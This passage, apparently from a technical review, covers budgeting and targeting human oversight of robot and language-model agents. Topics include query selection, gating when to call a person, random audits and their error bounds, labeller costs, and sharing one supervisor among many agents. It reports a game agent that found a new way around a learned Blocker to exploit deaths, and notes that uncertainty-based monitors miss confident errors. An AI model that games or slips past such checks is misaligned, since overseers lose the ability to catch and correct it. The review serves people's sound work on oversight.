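One possible reason is that selecting by disagreement favours near-ties, which people answer almost at random. *S-EPOA* (2024) proves that, for models with equally large random errors, disagreement rises as two clips get closer in quality. Suppose two models misjudge the difference in reward by 1, in opposite directions. If the clips are equally good, the models estimate differences of +1 and −1, and put the first clip's chance of winning at 73% and 27%. If the first clip is better by 4, they estimate 5 and 3, and both give it at least a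 95% chance.

Expected information gain avoids much of this problem:

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The gain is 0.16 bits when two models predict 73% and 27%, and 0.71 bits when they predict 95% and 5%, although the votes are split one to one in both cases. As *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) explains, the formula finds pairs on which each model is confident but the models disagree. The owner can probably answer such a question, and the answer will show that some of the models are wrong.

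Recent results with language models cast doubt on whether selecting cases actively is worth the effort. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection with an active method that picks the requests on which a model is most uncertain, and then the pairs of answers with the largest estimated difference in reward. The researchers trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters to be helpful, harmless or good at following instructions, using AI judges in place of people. Active selection brought no consistent improvement in win rate and took about 20 times as long per cycle. It did help in one case, where a small model lost much of its general ability in some of the runs that used random selection.

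*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found that some earlier selection methods did worse than random selection. They identified good answers, but pairing two good answers gave the model too little contrast to learn from. Choosing pairs with a clear expected gap in quality worked better. Information-directed exploration had more favourable results, though partly because of other changes.

Selection may matter more for a robot whose clips are mostly repetitive than for a language model, whose new answers already vary a good deal. Trainers should still compare any selection rule with random picks before adopting it. They can also choose whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that select the question and the annotator together. In a shared home, that could mean sending questions about the desk to the person who works at it.

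### Finding the labels an AI probably got wrong

Another approach is to let an AI label everything and save people for its likely mistakes. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a way to find those mistakes without knowing the right answers:

1. A language model labels every comparison, following a written description of what people want.
2. A reward model trains on those labels.
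3. For each pair, the software subtracts the reward of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one. A large positive margin means that the label fits the general pattern, and a margin near or below zero means that it doesn't.
4. The software sorts the pairs by margin and looks for sharp bends in the resulting curve, which it uses as cut-offs. If the upper cut-off is +2, it trusts labels with margins above +2 and automatically reverses those below −2. People label pairs starting from −2.
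5. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the trusted AI labels, with each human label repeated so that the AI labels do not swamp it. Many doubtful pairs are left out at first. The procedure then returns to step 3.

Xu and colleagues tested RLTHF on two public datasets, one of conversations with an assistant and one of summaries. On the conversations, GPT-4o's labels agreed with the reference labels 74.7% of the time. With human labels for roughly 9,700 of the 161,000 comparisons (6%), the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy. On the summaries, human labels for 7% of the data raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. Having people label the same number of random comparisons brought only small gains.

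Policies trained on the resulting data also did well. On the conversations, the RLTHF policy won 58.1% of comparisons with a common starting model, against 55.7% for a policy trained on the full set of human labels and 52.5% for one trained with randomly placed human labels. Human labels were essential to the result. When the researchers ran the loop with a weaker AI labeller and no human labels, accuracy stayed around 75% for five rounds, but it reached 87.7% with human labels.

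The saving is probably smaller with real people. The study took its "human" answers from existing datasets, after the 20% to 25% of labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores had been reversed. This made the answers unusually consistent, in a way that suits a reward model. RLTHF also depends on the AI's mistakes being exceptions. If the AI labels every newspaper as rubbish, the reward model learns this as a rule, and the wrong labels get large positive margins.

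### Calling a person while the agent runs

The simplest gate is a person who watches and takes over when necessary. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to solve a problem with DAgger, which can switch control between the person and the policy at every step. A driver whose steering only sometimes affects the car feels a lag and starts to overcorrect, so the recorded actions get worse. In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the person takes control when they see danger and keeps it until the car is safe, and only those recoveries are added to the training data.

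HG-DAgger also learns a threshold above which the policy's uncertainty is considered dangerous. The policy consists of several networks, and its uncertainty is measured by how much their proposed actions differ. The software records the uncertainty at each takeover and sets the threshold to the average of the last quarter of the records. In simulation, a trained car had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started in situations below the threshold, compared with 7.5 when it started above it. On a real test car with simulated obstacles, HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road, while DAgger collided once and left the road once, but Kelly and colleagues had too little data to show a reliable difference. HG-DAgger requires a person's constant attention and does not suit tasks where people can't react in time.

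In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot decides when to call the human, within a budget. At each step, it checks novelty and risk. Novelty is how much the actions chosen by several copies of the policy differ, much like doubt in HG-DAgger. Risk is 1 − Q, where Q estimates the chance of completing the task from the current situation, counting later success for slightly less. The robot checks risk as well as novelty because a familiar situation can still be difficult, such as lowering a ring onto a peg.

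The thresholds depend on how often the supervisor is willing to be called. If the supervisor accepts calls on 1% of steps and the robot has 10,000 earlier steps on record, the risk threshold is the value that 100 of those steps exceeded. The novelty threshold is set the same way, so in the worst case the two can produce calls on about 2% of steps. The supervisor hands back control once the robot's proposed actions are close to the supervisor's own and the risk is below its usual level. This stricter condition prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth.

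Hoque and colleagues tested the method on the ring-and-peg task in simulation. Two earlier methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, call in the person when the robot's action is likely to differ from what the person would do.

| Method | Who calls | Takeovers per episode | Human actions per episode | Success alone after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.9 | 20 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 1.5 | 13 | 48% |
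| HG-DAgger | Person | 1.5 | 20 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 0.9 | 44 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted people least often but kept them longest, so part of its advantage may come from having more human data. Without either the novelty or the risk test, success fell to 49%. On a real surgical robot that routed a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference too small to be strong evidence that ThriftyDAgger is better.

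The benefit was clearer when one person supervised several robots. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With methods in which the robots requested help, people played a card-matching game between requests. The robots completed 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 5.1 with HG-DAgger, where people had to watch all three robots and could not play. People also matched 33 pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 21 with LazyDAgger.

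### Learning when to call

Novelty is an imperfect guide to danger. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan describe a simulated car that is heading the wrong way, but an uncertainty-based gate is unlikely to call for human help. They note that a dangerous place can stop looking uncertain after a few visits. A gate trained to imitate people's takeovers made the opposite mistake and called for help when the car was safe, probably because the people had been overcautious.

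Their system, AGSA, learns the gate from people's opinions of its calls. The gate estimates the long-term value of calling and of not calling, and calls when calling has the higher value. After each call, the person says whether it was justified, drives for a few steps, and then says whether this stretch of driving was better than their previous one. Both judgments train the gate. The driving policy gets a reward of −1 for the action just before each call and 0 for its other actions, and it never copies the person's driving.

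The researchers tested AGSA with students who were new to the simulator, and added random delays and bursts of speed to make their control worse. AGSA needed a person for 39.5% of the 20,000 training steps, and the trained car completed 40% of its test drives. Two other methods needed someone watching throughout training. Cars trained with Proxy Value Propagation completed 17% of test drives, and those trained with RLIF, which penalises the action before each human takeover, completed 19%. Proxy Value Propagation had done far better in its developers' own tests, with more training and without the added delays, so the comparison mainly shows how AGSA performs with poor operators. The AGSA car had more safety violations per test drive than the RLIF car, perhaps because it drove further.

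In AGSA, however, people judge only the calls that the gate makes, so they correct false alarms directly but not missed calls. Missed calls have to be inferred from a reward model trained on stretches that people drove.

### Self-questioning in language-model agents

A language-model agent can put its doubts into words, so the person gets a specific question instead of a bare alarm. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time*, built such an agent, ARIA, for the payment service TikTok Pay. It checks whether a new customer is the same person as someone on a watchlist:

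1. ARIA looks up relevant rules and past cases in its store of knowledge, then reaches a provisional verdict with reasons.
2. It answers a fixed set of questions about that verdict. What evidence supports it? What did it assume? Does it know the relevant rule, and could the rule be out of date? Does the verdict match similar past cases?
3. It rates its confidence as high, moderate or low.
4. If confidence is moderate or low and some of the question budget remains, it asks an expert for whatever is missing, such as a verdict or an explanation of a rule. The expert also sees its answers from step 2.
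5. It stores the reply with a date and compares it with older entries. It marks rules that the reply replaces, and can ask a follow-up question if two rules still conflict.

In one example, the names and dates of birth matched, but the watchlist gave no nationality. ARIA favoured a match but found that it had no rule for missing nationalities, so it asked for one.

He et al. tested ARIA on 11,846 real cases in chronological order, of which only 156 were true matches. All the methods in the table used GPT-4o. The counts were calculated from the published rates.

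| How the agent chose its questions | With 100 questions | With 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 124 matches found, 3,500 false alarms | 134 found, 2,700 false alarms |
| When a simple confidence score was low | 125 found, 3,300 false alarms | 136 found, 2,500 false alarms |
| ARIA | 130 found, 3,000 false alarms | 139 found, 2,300 false alarms |

ARIA did best, but with 1,000 questions it found only five more matches than random questioning. The selection of cases also explains only part of its lead, and what people could tell the agent seems to have mattered at least as much. With 100 questions, ARIA found three fewer matches without self-questioning and six fewer when experts could give only verdicts, without explanations.

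### Reviewing an agent's plans at fixed points

For a long project, people can review the plan at set moments, whether or not the agent has doubts. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that spend ten hours training another language model. In 1,338 recorded runs, the agents fixed bugs and tuned settings competently, but they changed strategy (the choice of training algorithm, data source and sequence of stages) between consecutive experiments only 2.1% of the time.

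The researchers then tried human guidance at two decision points. Before training, a reviewer could approve the agent's plan or ask for changes. On competition mathematics problems, the agent proposed imitating worked examples, and the reviewer asked it to spend most of its time on reinforcement learning. The agent carried out the new plan well, but it stuck to that plan too, and its best score came early in the run.

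At the other decision point, midway through a run, the researchers copied the run and told the agent in the copy to switch to a particular alternative strategy. Given the same remaining time, the copy beat the original on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 percentage points. When they only asked the agent to reconsider, without naming an alternative, it reaffirmed its strategy every time.

These comparisons used one run per benchmark, and the researchers chose both when to intervene and which alternative strategy to propose. The comparisons show that a better strategy was available, but other reviewers might not have found it. They still give a reason to schedule a review midway through a long task and to assign it to someone who knows enough to propose a different strategy.

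### When the agent is confident and wrong

Reaffirming a bad strategy is an example of a general weakness. If the agent decides when to ask, it won't ask about mistakes it makes with high confidence. Adding more reward models may not help, because they all learn from the same labels. If every piece of paper in the owner's early clips went into the recycling, all five models may strongly favor recycling the newspaper. The models then don't disagree, so the owner never sees the pair.

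ARIA's results suggest how many errors can go unnoticed. Even with no limit on questions in one test, it asked 3,121, about a quarter of the number of cases, and still missed 9 of the 156 matches and raised about 1,400 false alarms. He et al. do not report how confident it was in those cases.

One defence is to have people also check some confident answers to unfamiliar problems. *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) has a model answer each problem several times and treats agreement among the answers as confidence. People check the least consistent cases, along with the consistent ones that are furthest, in the model's internal representation, from problems people have already confirmed it gets right. After four rounds, CoAct beat the strongest rival method by four to eight percentage points on reasoning tasks. CoAct also trains on the model's own confident answers and generates new problems,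 so the gain cannot be attributed to the extra checks alone. CoAct would still miss a confident error on a problem that closely resembles the confirmed ones.

RLTHF includes a small human check of the labels it rates as most reliable. People see less than 0.1% of this data, and if they often disagree with the labels, the trainers rewrite the AI's instructions. This check would reveal a badly misunderstood task, but would probably miss an error that affects one label in a thousand.

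People can also look for problems themselves. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) reviews six interfaces, including Kompatscher's, which arranges groups of clips on a map that people can explore. An owner browsing the map might notice a cluster of clips in which newspapers disappear, even if every reward model scores those clips highly.

### What random checks can guarantee

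Only random checks give a bound that doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. The trainers fix a share q of all cases, draw them by lot, and have a person judge each one. If the agent makes K errors, the chance that the checks miss all of them is about

(1 − q)^K

| Share checked | Chance of missing all of 20 errors | Errors needed for a 95% chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
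| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 20% | 1% | 14 |

The last column is close to 3/q, so if a 5% check finds no errors, the trainers can be about 95% confident that there were fewer than 60. This limit does not depend on the number of cases, so 60 errors could be 6% of 1,000 cases or 0.06% of 100,000. If the check finds errors, dividing their number by q gives an estimate of the total. Two errors in a 5% check suggest about 40 overall, though the true number could plausibly be as high as 125.

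Catching rare errors this way takes many checks. Suppose ARIA did not ask about any of the nine matches it missed. A random 5% check of the cases it did not ask about would have had a 63% chance of missing all nine, and the trainers would have had to check about 28% for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It therefore makes sense to check more where mistakes are serious. The tidying robot could put everything it would otherwise throw away in a box for the owner to look through, while the owner checks only a small random share of the objects it moves from place to place.

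The calculation also assumes that people recognise every error they see. If they spot only 80% of errors, a 5% check works like a 4% one, and the limit rises from 60 errors to 75. The sample must not depend on the agent's confidence, and the agent must not be able to predict which cases people will check. With a real-time gate, the sample must also include stretches when the agent did not call.

Random checks need not take much away from training, because people's answers also serve as labels. In the language-model experiments, random labels were often about as useful as selected ones. An owner who compares twenty pairs each evening could choose ten at random and the other ten from disagreements and unfamiliar situations, though no study has tested this split. If the robot made no errors on the random pairs for 30 evenings, the owner could be about 95% confident that it gets fewer than 1%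 of such cases wrong, as long as its policy has not changed. The count has to start again after an update.

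## Budgeting human time

Random checks are simple to set up, but they use a lot of human time when mistakes are rare. Trainers can estimate how much before training starts. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, worked out a formula for this while training game-playing agents to avoid "catastrophes", meaning actions that a person finds unacceptable even from a beginner:

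time cost = seconds per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

The formula gives the time a person spends labeling everything the agent tries to do until there are enough examples of catastrophes to train a classifier. In *Pong*, the person took 0.8 seconds to label each observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in every 166 observations, and the classifier needed 120 examples of catastrophes. The total labeling time was 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

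After the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations. If the person had started with an agent like that, they would have needed 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, which is 111 days without a break or 333 eight-hour working days.

As an agent's behaviour improves, finding its remaining faults takes more human time. The faults are no harder to recognise, but a person has to review far more good behaviour to see the same number of them. Suppose the owner of a tidying robot needs ten seconds to judge a clip, and one clip in 500 shows the robot mishandling pills. Finding 20 examples for the trainers will take the owner about 28 hours. If training cuts the fault to one clip in 5,000, finding another 20 will take about 278 hours.

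Trainers can save time by collecting examples of serious mistakes early, provided someone can block the mistakes or they happen in a simulator. Saunders and colleagues also suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes. But early examples may not resemble the mistakes the agent makes later, as happened in one of their games.

### What 4.5 hours of oversight achieved

The full experiment had three stages:

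1. For 4.5 hours, a person watched a new agent play a slowed-down game. When the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person blocked the action, substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. Two of the researchers, William Saunders and Girish Sastry, did this work themselves.
2. A classifier, the "Blocker", learned to imitate the person's decisions. The researchers set its threshold low, so that it would rather block a safe action than let a catastrophe through.
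3. The Blocker replaced the person, and the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| *Space Invaders* | Shooting the agent's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| *Road Runner* | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

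Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Blocking did not seem to slow the agents' learning, and the *Pong* Blocker also worked on other agents, including one previously trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018), in a short version of *Trial without Error*, estimated the saving for *Space Invaders*. Labelling about 40,000 frames took four hours, and watching all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours. (Simple division gives 500 hours, but the agent repeated each action for four frames, which probably explains the difference.)

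*Road Runner* was harder because an agent can score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the easy first level. The first Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training data probably contained nothing like this, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight.

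The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker, and trained it again. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Those 20 minutes were probably the best-spent time in the project, although the researchers also had to spend time watching videos to find out what had gone wrong.

Saunders and colleagues also tried letting the agent cause catastrophes and penalizing it heavily each time. The agent never stopped causing them completely. In *Pong*, it gradually lost what it had learned about avoiding the forbidden zone and had to relearn it by entering the zone again. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place permanently, though it needs no more human time unless the agent finds a way around it.

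These were favourable conditions for human oversight. Every catastrophe could be prevented at the last moment, so the person needed no skill at the game, and all the catastrophes occurred near the start. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms, an agent of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall from. The researchers estimated that watching all those frames would take at least a year of human work. At the *Pong* rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years of continuous watching.

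### An estimate for a language-model agent

The same formula works for an agent whose behaviour takes minutes to judge. Suppose a language-model agent makes purchases for a company, and the trainers want 40 examples of it accepting terms that the company would reject. If an expert takes six minutes to read each purchase record, and one purchase in 50 has this fault, finding the examples will take an estimated 6 × 50 × 40 = 12,000 minutes, or 200 hours.

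That figure assumes that all 40 examples come from the first agent. If the trainers instead collect ten in each of four rounds, and each round of training halves the fault rate, the cost rises quickly:

| Round | Purchases per fault | Hours to find ten faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 400 | 400 |

The total is now 750 hours, more than half of them in the last round. The later examples are likely to be more useful, but few projects could pay to collect the same number in every round. With a fixed 50 hours per round, the expert would find about ten faults in the first round and only one or two in the last. Trainers can also reduce the hours needed by choosing which purchases the expert sees.

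The fault rate is usually the least reliable part of the estimate. Suppose the expert checks 100 purchases as a pilot, which takes ten hours, and finds two faults. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24% to 7%, so finding 40 faults could take from 57 to about 1,650 hours. Finding ten faults in a pilot of 500 purchases would narrow the range to roughly 110 to 420 hours, but that pilot would take 50 hours. A small pilot can show that a project would take far too long, but it can't give a reliable estimate of the hours needed.

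An agent's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much human time it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation called READY, in which two systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 points. For each to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. For 2,000 purchases, at six minutes per review, the difference would be about 19 hours. One likely reason is that some systems are better at signalling which of their answers are doubtful.

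### Setup and waiting

Collecting demonstrations takes people much longer than the recordings last. In *Zetta-RSR*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two operators demonstrate household tasks to a robot for four eight-hour days. The operators produced 600 demonstrations, totalling 24 hours of recorded movement, in 64 hours of combined work. An average demonstration lasted 2.4 minutes but took 6.4 minutes of labour, including preparation, resetting the scene and breaks.

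The robots then collected more data with help from a software assistant, which adjusted their position or took over when they got stuck. One operator supervised four robots for about six hours while they recorded 600 successful attempts. Zheng and colleagues counted all of this time, including periods when the operator only watched. They were less careful in their headline comparison, which is between six hours of human effort and data "equivalent to" 48 hours of human collection. The 48 hours are the length of the recordings, not the labour time, and half of those recordings came from a simulator. The researchers also did not record the time they spent preparing and debugging the simulation.

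As in the drone-landing experiment, counting only the minutes of active control understates the time the person spends. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, trained a simulated robot to install windows with a real person supervising. The robot learned to seat the window in every test, and the person controlled it for only 12 to 15 minutes. But training lasted three hours, and the person had to be ready to take over at any time. If the person watched throughout, they spent 12 to 15 times as long supervising as they did controlling the robot. Some of that time may have been unnecessary, since in the easier of the two experiments the robot passed 95% success after about half an hour.

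### Training the labellers and keeping them alert

Some guidance requires skills that take a long time to learn. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *HELP* that training someone to control a robot remotely often takes weeks or months. The operator has to learn consistent habits, such as slowing down before inserting a test tube, because the robot will copy them. Four weeks of full-time training is 160 hours, which would be most of the budget for a small project.

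People also need rest. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) had people supervise a simulated car for about 50 minutes, driving it themselves for 8,316 of the 30,000 steps, and then rest for at least three hours. On that schedule, a person can complete only two sessions in an eight-hour day, so ten hours of supervision would take six working days. The researchers did not measure fatigue, and judging written records may be less tiring than watching a car that could crash at any second. Trainers can check for fatigue by comparing labels from the beginning and end of each session.

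Even alert people miss things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that caused no visible error, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of the particular fault. More time per label might not have helped. For the purchasing agent, it would probably be better to spend a few hours at the start listing the terms to look for.

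Unreliable corrections also increase the human time needed for each useful one. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated that the human action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of the corrections they recorded. If a correction takes ten seconds, getting one that improves on the robot's action takes between 14 and 19 seconds on average.

### When the labels disagree

Mistaken labels become a bigger problem as faults become rarer. Suppose the experts catch 90% of the purchasing agent's faults and wrongly flag 5% of its good purchases. If 40 of 2,000 purchases are bad, the experts will flag 36 of those and 98 of the 1,960 good ones. Almost three-quarters of the flagged purchases would be false alarms, so a classifier trained on them would learn mostly from mislabeled examples.

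A second expert can recheck the 134 flagged purchases, along with a random 5% of the others to estimate how many faults the first expert missed. This takes much less time than rechecking every purchase, which would double the time spent judging. Where the two experts still disagree, a third can settle a question of fact, such as whether the contract contained a cancellation fee. If they disagree about whether the fee was acceptable, a majority vote may hide a real difference in values. The trainers then need time to talk to the people involved or to ask the company to set a policy.

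With these extra costs, the budget for the purchasing agent might look like this:

| Item | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Written standards and a pilot | Six hours of writing, then 100 purchases | 16 |
| Training | Three labellers for one day each | 24 |
| Judging | 2,000 purchases at six minutes each | 200 |
| Second opinions | 134 flagged purchases and 93 others | 23 |
| Attention checks | 20 purchases with known faults, mixed in with the rest | 2 |
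| Breaks and waiting | One-fifth of the judging time | 45 |
| Total | | 310 |

These quantities are assumptions that each project should replace with its own, but with them the extra items add more than 100 hours to the original 200. The quantities don't include the time engineers spend building the labelling software or retraining the agent.

The last step is to multiply by pay, which varies far more than the other quantities. In the 2017 preference experiments, about five hours of simple comparisons cost $36, but a contracts expert would cost much more. At an assumed $100 an hour, the formula alone gives $20,000 and the fuller budget $31,000. A quote from the people who will do the work is more useful than an average rate, and it should state whether they charge for training, breaks and time waiting for the agent.

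### How the burden changes over rounds

As an agent improves, people need to correct it less often. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Robot Learning on the Job* with a system called Sirius, in which a person supervised a robot arm and intervened when necessary. Sirius then retrained the robot, giving extra weight to the corrections and ignoring what the robot had done just before each one. The researchers tested it on two simulated tasks and two real ones, fitting gears onto shafts and packing coffee pods.

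Over three rounds, the share of steps under human control fell in all four tasks, and it fell further than with IWR, an earlier method of learning from interventions. In a simulated task of fitting a nut onto a column, people intervened less often and each intervention was shorter. By the last round, the robot worked by itself most of the time in the gear-fitting task.

However, the person didn't necessarily spend less time on each round as this share fell. A round of Sirius ended only when the interventions had produced a third as many steps as the original demonstrations, and the person had to watch the whole round. A better robot needed fewer interventions, so reaching that total took longer, much as in *Pong*. Suppose a round needs 3,000 steps of human control. If the person controls 30% of all steps, the round lasts 10,000 steps, or about 22 minutes at the robot's speed of roughly 7.5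 actions a second. If the share falls to 5%, the round lasts 60,000 steps, or about two and a quarter hours.

The time a person spends watching the robot has a use beyond training. With the person's help, the robot completed every task, so a factory could count some of those hours as ordinary production. *Mulligan* (2026) describes a similar result for a more recent system, where a person supervised every attempt while the robot was learning. Together they completed 98% of 1,009 attempts at three real tasks, and at least 90% in every round. As with the earlier system, the share of human control generally fell over the rounds.

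*Mulligan* also shows why that share can be misleading. A low share can simply mean that the robot is practising what it already does well. The system in *Mulligan* gives the robot more practice in situations where it does badly. On one task, threading a nut, people controlled the robot for about the same share of the time as with a comparison method, but that share was higher relative to how often the robot failed in separate tests. This would be expected if the trainers were directing their help to the hard cases.

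Training can also increase the burden on the person. Li and colleagues found that, without a penalty for needing help, their simulated car learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road, because a person always took over and the algorithm assigned value to what happened next. The car completed none of its test drives without the penalty and 83% with it. The penalty applied only at the start of each takeover and depended on how far the car's action differed from the person's. With a fixed penalty, the car learned to stay where it was and failed completely.

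When people took over from the agent less often and kept control for longer each time, the success rate dropped to about 40%, though the researchers ran this version only once. Trainers should therefore budget for total supervised time and expect frequent, short takeovers early in training.

Sirius's measurement of workload had several limitations. Only one person supervised each task, so the results could reflect that person's skill or caution. The supervisor took about two seconds to react, and the robot took some 15 more actions in that time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the share of human control is a simplistic measure because it leaves out the mental effort of constant watching.

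### Sharing one person among many agents

The obvious way to save human time is to have one person supervise several agents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes a supervisor's attention as a scarce resource to be allocated, since nobody can follow hundreds of agents in detail. It argues for clear rules on when an agent should stop and ask. Supervisors also need an accurate idea of how reliable each agent is, or they will watch the wrong ones.

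*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) replaced constant watching with an automatic failure detector. The detector compares what a robot is doing with all the human demonstrations and raises an alarm if even the closest match is poor. The alarm joins a queue, and the first free operator takes over. The detector was nearly 95% accurate on four real tasks, averaging its accuracy on failed and successful attempts. Over several rounds, ARMADA reduced the need for intervention more than twice as much as earlier methods that required full-time supervision. The detector still misses some failures, so random checks are still needed.

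A simple calculation shows how busy a shared operator would be. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses

share of time occupied = number of robots × intervention time / running time

For a robot handling test tubes, the operator intervened for 42 of the 1,365 seconds of running time. With ten such robots, the operator would be busy 30.8% of the time. On three other tasks, the figure ranged from 8.5% to 23.6%. These are projections from one robot at a time, and an average is little help in predicting queues. If the ten robots needed help at unrelated moments, roughly a quarter of the test-tube calls would come while the operator was already helping another robot. The wait might be acceptable if the robot can pause safely, but not if it is holding something over the edge of a table.

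Zhai and colleagues had two people supervise twelve real robots. A floor operator walked among the robots, reset their scenes and pressed a key when one needed help, and a trained teleoperator took control from a fixed desk. This division meant that neither person had to keep switching tasks, and only one needed long training. The floor operator also learned where the robots tended to fail and set up those situations on purpose, which reduces the number of uneventful attempts per useful failure. After training, the robots succeeded in 80% to 95% of attempts on four tasks. The controlled comparisons that Zhai and colleagues emphasise tested software for selecting useful parts of the recordings, so it is less clear how much the division of labour contributed.

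Language-model agents compete for a person's attention differently, because they can do other work while their questions wait. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person. Each agent lacks one piece of information, which it can ask for or try to find in old records. The model adds a penalty for every period that a task remains unfinished, every search, every interruption, and every answer. It matters that interruptions and answers are counted separately, because an agent may find the information after sending its question. If it then withdraws the question, the person has lost time to the interruption but not to answering.

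Searching the records again becomes less worthwhile after each failure, so at some point the agent should ask a human. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the information, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has about a 14% chance, because each failure makes it more likely that the information is missing.

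The most urgent question shouldn't always come first. Suppose each period before an agent finishes adds a penalty of 3 for agent A and 1 for agent B. A has two periods of other work left, while B can do nothing until it gets an answer. The person can answer one question per period. If the person answers A first, both agents finish after two periods, for a total penalty of 8. If the person answers B first, B finishes after one period and A still finishes after two, so the total is 7. More generally, Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that scores each agent separately is always optimal.

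They therefore developed a rule that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules. It also had the lowest average cost in a test with real language-model agents doing procurement tasks. But the model, which puts a price on people's time, doesn't account for fatigue. It assumes that people always answer correctly and are equally likely to be available however many questions they have already answered.

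The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that this omission is serious because current ways of overseeing agents make people worse at the job. It also warns of a feedback loop in which training reinforces the effects of poor oversight. For example, if a tired supervisor approves bad purchases, those approvals become labels, and the next agent learns to make more bad purchases. Filling a supervisor's every spare minute with another agent could therefore do more harm than good.

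## Making guidance go further as experience accumulates

An agent's experience can grow much faster than the time people have to judge it. Suppose the tidying robot records 1,000 clips a day and its owner compares twenty pairs, which is 40 clips, or 4% of the total. The manufacturer then sells a hundred of these robots, which share one policy and together record 100,000 clips a day. If people still compare only twenty pairs, they see 0.04% of the clips. The other 99,960 can affect training only through what the reward model or the policy generalises from the 40 that people judged.

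The error rate that random checks can rule out depends on how many cases people check, not on how many there are, so checking a small share is not a problem in itself. But the same error rate produces more errors as cases accumulate. A rate of 0.5% means 50 errors in 10,000 cases and 5,000 in a million. More experience also brings rarer situations. If one clip in 50,000 shows a robot finding a hearing aid among the toys, the hundred robots will record about two such clips a day, and the twenty pairs will have less than a 0.1% chance of including either.

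### The limit set by a fixed number of labels

Extra practice can't make up for missing labels indefinitely. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on how much a policy can gain over its starting point:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, and K is how far the policy may move from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. σ is the standard deviation of the answers' true quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given request.

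M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the request. The policy can expect only average quality from answers nobody has judged, so it can do no better than pick the best judged one. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of n random answers is on average at most about σ√(2 log n) above the mean. K has a similar effect, because moving a distance of K is roughly like picking the best of e^K answers.

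If p is 0.1, the limit with 1,000 comparisons is 3.26σ, and letting the policy move beyond a KL of 5.3 does not raise it. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only 37%, to 4.45σ, and a hundred times as much practice would not raise it at all.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and training much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its choices. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, a better fit than growth proportional to the number of comparisons or to its square root. However, the theory assumes that judging one answer gives no information about similar answers. Real reward models generalise to similar cases, and a robot acts over many steps instead of writing one answer, so these exact numbers would not apply to it.

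### Getting more from the labels people have already given

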